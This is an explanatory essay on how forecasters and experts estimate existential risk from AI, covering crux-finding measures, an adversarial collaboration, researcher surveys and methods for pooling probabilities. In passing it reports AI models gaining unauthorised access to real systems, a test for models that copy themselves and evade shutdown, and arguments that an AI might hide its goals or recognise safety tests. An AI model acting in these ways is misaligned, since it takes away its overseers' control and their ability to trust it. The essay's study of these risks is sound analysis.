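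The institute didn't ask for the risk after a no, because it can be calculated from the other answers. For Yael it is 19.4%. For the answers to be consistent, the chance of a yes multiplied by the risk after a yes can't exceed the total risk. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 incoherent forecasts, about 2% of the total.

Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as claims about causes. Someone who believes that strict AI laws reduce the risk might still say the risk will be higher if the US government passes them, because governments are more likely to pass such laws after something alarming has happened. Most participants seem to have answered this way, taking into account everything they would infer from a yes. That is the right reading for Bayes' rule, but it means we can't use their answers to decide which policies would help.

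### Value of information

A good crux has to be capable of changing someone's mind, and the change has to be reasonably likely. The institute combines the two in a measure called value of information. It is based on the log score, which rates a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If a person moves from credence q to credence p, her expected improvement in log score, judged by her new credence, is:

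gain(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Value of information is the average gain over the two possible answers, where X is the catastrophe:

VOI = P(yes) × gain(P(X | yes), P(X)) + P(no) × gain(P(X | no), P(X))

With base-10 logarithms, Yael's gain is 0.0066 after a yes and 0.0016 after a no, so the value of information is 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016 = 0.0032. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.234, so the METR question has about 1.4% of the maximum possible value. The institute uses this percentage to compare people with very different starting points. On this scale, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about six times as much as an equally likely move from 15% to 18%.

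A question has no value to someone whose credence would be the same whatever the answer. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's published data, a participant called Eve put the risk at 3% and would have stayed at 3% after a wave of severe AI-assisted cyberattacks.

Some alarming events also score poorly because people think they are very unlikely. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two large disasters by 2030, the second bigger than the first, but the sceptics' median probability for this was only 0.25%. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. A safety agency should watch for them, but someone choosing which question to research next would probably learn more from one about a more likely event.

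### Value of discrimination

Value of discrimination measures how much a question is expected to close the gap between two people. The institute first scores their disagreement by adding what each would gain by adopting the other's credence if the other were right. For credences a and b, this simplifies to:

disagreement = gain(a, b) + gain(b, a) = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

VOD = disagreement now − expected disagreement after the answer

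A positive result should bring the two people's views closer together. The institute's worked example pairs Yael with a sceptic called Blake on the METR question.

| | Blake's risk | Yael's risk | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.200% | 22.9% | 0.493 |
| After a yes | 0.220% | 30.5% | 0.696 |
| After a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 0.401 |

Blake gave a yes a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The institute pools these by multiplying their odds and taking the square root, which gives 22.2%. The expected disagreement is then 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401 = 0.466. The value of discrimination is about 0.026, or 5.35% of their present disagreement. In percentage points, the average gap falls from 22.7 to about 21.7. (Rosenberg and colleagues print 21.48, apparently by applying the 5.35% to the gap.)

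A yes would push the two further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more. They would move closer only if the answer were no, and almost entirely because Yael would become less worried.

The 5% also depends on whose probability for a yes we use. With Blake's 15%, the disagreement is expected to fall by nearly 10%. With Yael's 31.5%, it isn't expected to fall at all, because by conservation of expected evidence Yael can't expect to become less worried on average. A question can score well even if neither of them expects to be persuaded, because they disagree about what will happen and one of them is likely to be surprised.

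### Conditional trees

Good cruxes are hard to think of, so the institute systematically asked experts for them. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network that starts from a person's current estimate and branches at each event, with a new estimate on every branch. The interviewers asked for events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would greatly change the person's probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100, usually working through three dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea became one of the most valuable questions.

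A separate team turned the ideas into 75 questions with clear rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then scored 13 of them in more depth. They also scored ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but with only eight forecasters this could easily have been chance (p = 0.10).

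The highest-scoring question was whether by 2050 AI systems would kill more than a million people without anyone intending it, and experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the danger. It scored 6.3% of the maximum. The highest-scoring popular question, whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the alignment of superintelligence, scored 0.28%. Questions about AI-made films and language models playing chess scored close to zero.

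The factor of nine is very uncertain, partly because one person's answers can dominate an average of eight. The runner-up question, about AI systems cutting many people off from their money, votes, movement, internet access, housing or jobs, averaged 3.6% of the maximum, but one superforecaster's answers scored 25% and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so that scenario accounted for half of their total risk. The comparison also favoured the interview questions, because McCaslin and colleagues used the same eight people's quick scores to help choose which ones to test, but chose the website questions for popularity. Few people who write questions for those sites have long-term risks in mind. The study is still decent evidence that deliberately looking for informative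 questions works better than taking popular ones.

A separate group of 11 worried experts also scored some of the questions. The question that scored highest with them was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070, at 14.7% of the maximum, compared with 0.4% for the superforecasters. If it did, the experts would become more worried on average and the superforecasters less worried, perhaps because the superforecasters would take it as a sign that nobody had built AGI at all. The experts also found the questions for 2050 to 2070 much more informative than those for 2030, which suggests that the disagreement will be hard to settle soon.

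### The adversarial collaboration

Yael and Blake were among the 22 people in the institute's eight-week study in 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the institute's earlier forecasting tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), a peer-reviewed account of the study, appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

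The participants argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median risk estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. By the end, the most worried sceptic put the risk at 2%, and the least worried member of the concerned group put it at 2.4%.

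Even this change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had responded more to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something close to an argument from the other side, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

The organisers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on several dozen. The table shows the median answers for six of them, all with a 2030 deadline. The concerned group started from a median risk of 25% and the sceptics from 0.10%.

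| Question | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk after yes | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk after yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
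| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The METR question did the most to narrow disagreement. One of its two versions was the top crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The concerned group's median risk estimate would not change after a yes, because its members disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was close, while others would be reassured that testers had caught the problem in time.

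For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would pay attention if superforecasters did, but their median answer was that it would make no difference if alignment researchers did. The question about alignment researchers was also the most likely to widen the gap between the groups. The researchers would probably not halve their risk estimates, and the concerned group would then become more worried while the sceptics' views stayed the same. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated their peers' opinions as a sign that new evidence had appeared, rather than simply following the crowd.

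Several popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their estimate of the risk after seeing faster US economic growth, mandatory testing of AI systems, or a partisan split over AI. Ten participants said that growth of more than 15% in the world economy in a single year by 2070 would raise their estimate, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that AI was dangerously powerful, and others thought it would show that people could control it.

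### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups nearly agreed on how likely the wider set of bad outcomes was over a thousand years, but they disagreed about when these outcomes would happen. The set included extinction, AI halving the human population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| When the first of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
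| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

These are medians, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. The concerned group puts nearly all of its risk in this century, while the sceptics put most of theirs after 2200. Some sceptics expected a long delay between AI that can do most mental work and AI that can run the physical world. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

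The groups' totals are similar, but their expectations differ. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction before 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.02%. The sceptics gave a slightly higher chance than the concerned group that people would misuse AI in ways that make life much worse. The difference in timing helps explain why the 2030 questions achieved so little, because a sceptic who expects most of the danger after 2200 has no reason to expect clear signs of it by 2030.

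### What small updates mean

When each group was asked for the other's best arguments, it mostly gave the ones the other group had given. This is fairly good evidence that misunderstanding doesn't explain the lack of movement. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position had an important omission. It left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

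Different priors could explain the result without anyone being unreasonable. Moving from 0.12% to 20% takes a likelihood ratio of about 200. The participants had already seen most of the public evidence and learned few new facts from conversation. Their movements correspond to a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for the median sceptic and 0.75 for the median concerned participant. Even a yes on the METR question would raise the median sceptic's estimate only to 1%. The recruitment also made agreement less likely, because the organisers chose people for their opposing views, and the sceptics had already kept their low estimates through one long debate.

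People's priors here seem to come partly from how much they trust long arguments. Three sceptics named the number of steps needed for extinction as their main disagreement with the concerned group. Many sceptics thought that theories about complex events usually turn out to be wrong. The concerned group thought that precedents were a poor guide to something so new. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

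This difference may not be a general habit of mind. One commenter suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the other side. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them. On this view, failing to persuade a group with excellent forecasting records is a strong sign that the argument isn't good enough.

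The sceptics' failure to be persuaded by an argument is stronger evidence against it the more easily a sound argument would have persuaded them. Suppose an unsound argument would leave them unpersuaded 90% of the time. If a sound one would do so only 20% of the time, their response should lower a 50% credence in the argument to 18%. If they distrust long arguments so much that a sound one would leave them unpersuaded 60% of the time, the credence should fall only to 40%. The sceptics' caution may well make them better forecasters, but it also makes their resistance weaker evidence against any particular argument.

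The same commenter suspected that motives matter too. People who work on AI safety may like to believe that they are doing some of the most important work in history, while superforecasters would lose little by moving to 2% or 3%. Sceptics could also have motives, such as a reputation for not falling for predictions of doom. A biased person and a person with an unusual prior would both keep their estimates, so we can't tell them apart by their final estimates.

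Some disagreements may have no observable crux. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, classifies each side's premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. A test result could settle a factual premise and might help with a causal one, but it couldn't settle whether a future run by benevolent machines would be a catastrophe.

It is also unclear whether people can predict how new evidence would change their estimates. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median risk after two growing AI disasters was 37%. When they spent about an hour on the same question, it was 17%, so the event went from raising their estimate of the risk to lowering it. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much, but several later lowered their estimates because policymakers were paying attention. A value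 of information calculated from such answers is a rough guide at best.

### Waiting for 2030

The 2030 questions will also test each group's short-range forecasting. The mathematics question, for example, covers the Collatz conjecture and the Hilbert and Millennium Prize problems that were unsolved in 2023. The answer is yes if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers agrees that AI supplied the key pieces of a solution to at least one.

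The sceptics thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did, so a yes would count slightly in favour of the sceptics' forecasting. But most participants thought the achievement unlikely, so it was never much of a crux, and by their own account the result should barely change anyone's view of the risk. The sceptics' median would go from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's would be 20% after a yes and about 24% after a no.

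A yes to the METR question would change the sceptics' views much more. A yes requires evaluators to conclude that models can copy themselves, gather resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. In the incidents that Anthropic reported in 2026, its models gained unauthorised access to real systems, but those incidents don't establish all three abilities.

Most of these questions can be settled before the deadline only if the answer is yes, so the first answers will make AI look more eventful than the full set will. On the METR question, each year without a yes should slightly lower the concerned group's estimates.

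When the deadline passes, researchers will be able to compare what participants said they would believe with what they do believe. A sceptic who said they would move to 1% after a yes, but stays at 0.1%, might be biased or might have a good reason. One sceptic, James, pointed out in 2023 that models might meet the three conditions "only barely", which would justify a smaller update than he and the others had pictured.

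## Using and combining expert judgement

Until the 2030 deadlines pass, much of the evidence about AI risk is what informed people believe. We can treat an expert's stated probability like any other observation and give it a likelihood ratio.

Suppose an expert puts the probability of a risk at 10%. If she started at 2% and reached 10% by reasoning correctly from evidence, her odds went from 1:49 to 1:9, so her evidence had a likelihood ratio of about 5.4. A listener at 5% who has seen none of that evidence should apply the same ratio, which takes him to 22%, well above the expert's figure. A listener who has already seen all of it should stay at 5%. If the expert instead started at 25% and her evidence brought her down to 10%, the ratio is 1/3, and the first listener should drop to 1.7%.

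The same statement can therefore be a warning or a reassurance, depending on what the expert believed before seeing the evidence, and experts rarely say what that was. Listeners have to guess this from what they know about the experts, what the experts have read, and how the experts were chosen.

### Who counts as an expert

Nobody has experience of AI catastrophes, so people claim expertise on other grounds. AI researchers know how the systems work, safety researchers know the arguments about risk, and superforecasters have good records on short-term questions.

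The first two kinds of knowledge overlap less than one might expect. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. Of the participants, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the standard argument that AI systems would seek power, or had only heard the name, and 21% said they knew it fairly well or better. The safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about standard machine-learning concepts. An AI researcher's doubt that AI systems will seek power is much better evidence if she has studied the argument and rejected it than if she has never come across it.

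The choice of group can also determine the answer in advance. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk polled its attendees, and 59 agreed to publish their answers. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports that their median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with a mean of 34% and a range from 5% to 95%. People who think the risk is negligible rarely choose to work on it. If a group like this would have a median of at least 20% in 95% of worlds where the catastrophe is coming and 90% of worlds where it isn't, a median that high has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06.

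One commenter complained of an echo chamber in which organisers invite people who share a set of ideas, give them memos by leading proponents of those ideas, and then poll them. An organiser replied that attendees' votes decided which memos got the most attention, and that many people probably answered before reading any. These points count against the claim that the memos changed people's answers, but the organiser accepted that the attendees were a selected group.

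### The survey of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by writing to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022. They sent about 20,000 invitations in October 2023, described the topic vaguely and offered $50. They received responses from 2,778 people, 15% of those with working addresses, and published the results in a journal in 2025. Each person saw a random selection of the questions, so only 1,321 people answered the general question about extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

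Nearly everyone also divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%. The mean was 9%, down from 14% in 2022. Most people gave some probability to both extremes.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as an existential threat, and reports the complaint that its focus on speculative scenarios distracts from present harms such as discrimination. That complaint is about priorities and doesn't bear on whether the survey's 5% figure is accurate. Critics have also raised a more relevant worry, that concerned researchers may have been more eager to reply.

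AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that few people can have quit the survey in protest at the questions about extinction, since about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped those questions had been among the least worried, the median answer would still be 5%. But this worst-case calculation can't rule out bias from the 85% who never took part, because if all of them would have answered close to zero, the true median would be close to zero too.

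We have only indirect evidence about the 85% who didn't reply. Only about 10% of respondents called the social impacts of very advanced AI a particular interest of theirs, and those who had thought little or very little about the subject also had a median of 5%. This makes a large bias unlikely. But the respondents who had thought least about the subject, and so were least likely to have replied out of concern, also have the least informative opinions. A researcher who can't remember ever thinking about the question may write 5% to mean "unlikely but possible".

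How a question is asked also affects the answers. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates saw examples of rare events before estimating existential risks from AI, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who got the usual question. AI Impacts replies that someone who means 0.0001% but wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably come across other rare events, give similar or somewhat higher numbers.

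These replies are reasonable, but they only support the claim that researchers meant roughly what they wrote, not that their answers were right. Respondents received $50 for taking part, and nobody could reward them for accuracy because the question had no deadline. The survey is good evidence that AI researchers don't dismiss the risk, but much weaker evidence of how large it is.

### Tournaments and panels

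The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people more reason to think carefully by rewarding both accurate forecasts and written explanations that helped others improve their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, went through four stages of forecasting and debate.

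The institute now also runs a standing panel, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of experts and the public. Because a panel can put the same question to the same people again, it can separate a change of opinion from a change of respondents more easily than one-off surveys can. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the organisers did this in 2026 with a question about AI's effect on society by 2040.

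In May and June 2026, the panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert puts the risk at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists both thought that faster progress would leave less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a large one happened.

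*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. Assuming no additional safeguards, they gave 18 of them at least a 10% probability of catastrophe within five years. Even with practical safeguards, they gave all 24 a probability above 5%.

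"Catastrophe" here means something like a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to democracy or civil rights. The financial threshold is a tenth of the one in Carlsmith's chain, and humanity could recover from any of these. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The 24 figures therefore can't all describe separate disasters. If they did, and the disasters were independent, a 5% chance of each would imply a 71% chance of at least one within five years.

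The table puts these results side by side. The figures are medians, except for the Delphi study's, which is a mean.

| Group | Year asked | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 humans by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 humans by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
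| Delphi panel | 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar from dangerous capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Standing panel's experts, slow progress | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
| Standing panel's experts, rapid progress | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 10% |

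Quoting the 21.5% as the risk of human extinction is a serious mistake. But differences in the outcomes being estimated don't explain all of the variation, because the AI researchers and the safety leaders answered fairly similar questions and their medians differ by a factor of five.

### What short-range accuracy implies for 2100

A natural way to choose between groups is to check which has been more accurate so far. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had been settled by 2025. AI had progressed faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on four AI tests.

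| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence if the results were independent, but the same rapid improvement in language models produced all four. Someone who thinks the results amount to a single surprise should use a ratio between perhaps 2 and 4.

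The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected nearly twice as much carbon to be captured from the air as the superforecasters did, and both groups' forecasts were far too high. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts seem to have generally expected more change, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate.

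The typical member of each group did no better than simple rules that predict no change or continue the current trend. Such rules score well because most things change slowly. But a rule that always predicts no catastrophe would have a perfect record until one happened, so a forecaster can score well on short-range questions and still be badly wrong about 2100.

The institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so nobody can yet cite the tournament's scores as a reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%. Forecasting skill may still be relevant to predictions about 2100, since 38 questions on mixed subjects may not measure skill very well.

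The AI results still matter indirectly, because they affect how likely rapid progress seems. Suppose someone accepts the standing panel's risk estimates of 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and ignores everything in between. If the surprises raise her probability of rapid progress from 10% to 30%, her overall risk estimate rises from 2.8% to 4.4%. That is a real increase, but it would not resolve most of the disagreement between sceptics and worried people, because both groups in the institute's adversarial collaboration already expected powerful AI by 2100.

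There is some reason to give less weight to superforecasters' predictions about the speed of AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which both superforecasters and AI experts underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year the experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

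### Two ways to pool probabilities

Someone who doesn't want to choose between groups can merge their probabilities. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration ended with medians of 0.12% and 20%. Linear pooling takes the ordinary average:

(0.12% + 20%) / 2 = 10.06%

The other common rule is the geometric mean of the odds, which the institute used to combine Blake's and Yael's answers:

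√(0.0012/0.9988 × 0.20/0.80) = 0.0173

Odds of 0.0173 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.7%. The two rules therefore give results that differ by a factor of six, although both rules start from the same two numbers and weight the groups equally.

Linear pooling makes sense if the groups hold rival theories, one of which is right. If each theory has a 50% chance of being right, the law of total probability gives 10%. Linear pooling also preserves totals. Suppose two people agree that the total risk is 10%, but one divides it into 9% from misaligned AI and 1% from misuse, and the other does the reverse. Their linear pool is 5% for each cause, which adds up to 10%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.06% for each cause, or 6.1% in total.

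The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence better than linear pooling. Suppose the two groups see evidence that both consider ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Their probabilities rise to 1.2% and 71%. Pooling the new odds gives 14.8%, and so does pooling the old odds and then updating the result. With linear pooling, the order matters, since pooling the updated probabilities gives 36% but updating the pooled 10% gives 53%.

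A defender of linear pooling can explain this gap. The concerned group considered the evidence more likely, so its theory should gain weight when the evidence appears. With the weights adjusted from 50:50 to about 73:27 in that group's favour, linear pooling gives 53% either way. However, people who average forecasts rarely make this adjustment.

The linear pool is also more sensitive to high estimates, and the geometric pool to low ones. If the sceptics' figure were 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the linear pool would stay at about 10%, but the geometric pool would drop to 0.17%. If the concerned group's figure were 40% instead of 20%, the linear pool would double to 20%, but the geometric pool would rise only to 2.8%. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric pool zero regardless of the other answers. Some of the AI researchers answered 0%, so this rule can't be applied to their survey without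 first changing those answers.

The mean of 16.2% in that survey is a linear pool, and a minority of very worried researchers raised it well above the median of 5%. The median is a third way to combine forecasts, and in the tournament it was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. But a median discards information, since the survey's median would still be 5% if everyone who answered above 5% had said 90%. Combining forecasts of dates requires even more choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers before combining the curves.

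Linear pooling seems the better choice for the sceptics and the concerned group, because they look more like people with rival theories than people making small errors in reading the same evidence. Weighting the groups equally then amounts to judging their theories equally likely to be right. Someone who thinks the sceptics' theory is nine times as likely to be right as the concerned group's should use 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.1%.

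Both rules can also be too cautious. Suppose two experts start at 5%, study completely separate evidence and each reach 20%. Either rule gives 20%, but each expert's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4.75, and applying both ratios to the prior gives 54%. If the experts had instead studied the same evidence, 20% would be right. We need to know how much their information overlaps before we can combine their answers properly.

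### Agreement without independence

Averaging improves accuracy because people's errors partly cancel out, which happens less when everyone makes the same error. If n people's errors are equally large, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, the average of their answers is only as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of 1,321 researchers have a correlation of just 0.1, their answers carry about as much information as ten independent estimates, and surveying a million more researchers would add the equivalent of less than one more. The mean of 16.2% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, but this measures how well the sample represents researchers who would answer such a survey, not how close their average is to the truth.

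Nobody can measure how correlated experts' errors about existential catastrophe are, because nobody knows what the errors are. The tournament results suggest that the correlation isn't small for forecasts about AI, since both groups underestimated progress on all four tests. The Delphi method probably raises it further, because reading other people's reasons makes experts' final answers less independent, although it also helps them correct misunderstandings.

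Language models are an extreme example. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers Grace and colleagues' general question. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers.

Suppose someone who starts with a 5% probability of catastrophe treats each model as an independent expert and gives its answer a likelihood ratio of only 1.05. Multiplying 241 such ratios gives about 128,000, so she would become more than 99.9% sure of catastrophe, even though every model's answer was about 10%.

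The models learned from much of the same text, which probably included published surveys of experts. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. The models' estimates would probably have clustered near 10% whether or not AI will cause a catastrophe, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Newer models agreed even more closely, but Kauk notes that they may simply share more training data or similar alignment methods.

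The main problem here is duplication, not lack of forecasting skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its tests. But 240 near-copies of a skilled forecaster's opinion are worth little more than a single copy.

Kauk found that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest. This is harder to explain as repetition. The more expensive models may be better at analysing the danger, or they may have absorbed more of the literature written by worried people. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates change when developers keep published estimates out of the training data. If models trained that way still agreed on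 10%, their agreement would be more informative.

### Why experts disagree

Field found that experts' opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The other group saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Despite this split, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

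People in the first group knew less about AI safety research. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

Reading about the risks may make people worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about them. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Field also gave people randomly chosen passages to read, and their views hardly changed. This is only weak evidence that reading doesn't make people worried, because the passages were short and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

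A more detailed approach is to use a model to locate where experts disagree. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) did this for the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They estimated what each man's published arguments implied for three steps towards catastrophe, then divided the weight at each step between Bostrom's view and Goertzel's.

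| Step | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| People fail to contain the AI | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| It fails to develop safe goals by itself | 95% | 50% | 90% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives a risk of 51% for Bostrom and 10% for Goertzel. With the chosen weights, the combined risk is 25%. Baum and colleagues stress that these numbers are illustrative. They set three other steps to 100%, including the creation of a self-improving AI, so the totals are probably too high.

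The breakdown shows that most of the fivefold gap comes from the second and third steps. It also lets a reader agree with Goertzel about one argument and Bostrom about another, which averaging their conclusions doesn't allow. Weighting them equally at each step gives 26%, while averaging their conclusions gives 31%.

A reader can also update one step when relevant evidence arrives. Bostrom argued that a fairly weak AI might hide its goals until it was strong enough to act on them, while Goertzel thought it would give itself away first. Baum and colleagues gave Bostrom's view a weight of 10%, partly because the AI systems of 2017 were far from able to deceive people in this way. That weight looks low now that models often recognise safety tests. But raising it to 90% increases the overall risk only from 25% to 29%, because they assumed that who is right changes the chance of containment by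 just 10 percentage points. A reader who thinks it matters more would have to change that assumption as well.

### Deferring to experts or judging their arguments

Baum and colleagues recommend taking a side when the other side's arguments are clearly flawed, and otherwise giving some weight to both. Some people would go further and defer to experts completely. A reader of one persuasive essay may not know the best replies to it, and is in a poor position to overrule people who have spent years on the subject.

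Deferring to experts works well for weather forecasts, because forecasters learn from thousands of past mistakes and anyone can check their records. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that forecasters can't build up such a record on AGI itself, and recommends forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. A record is even harder to build for existential catastrophe. Anyone who defers must also choose whom to defer to, and a person who picks the safety leaders will get a far higher estimate of the risk than one who picks the superforecasters. To choose well, she needs some opinion about which group reasons better about this subject, and therefore some opinion about the arguments themselves.

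She can instead defer to others on the parts of the question where they have relevant experience. AI researchers probably know better than she does how training shapes a system's behaviour. But they have no special knowledge of how governments would react to a disaster, and a historian or a superforecaster may predict that better. Each adviser needs to know what the earlier steps assume, or she can't validly combine their probabilities.

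If someone judges the arguments herself, the opinions of experts who relied on the same arguments are useful to her only because those experts might have noticed a mistake she missed.

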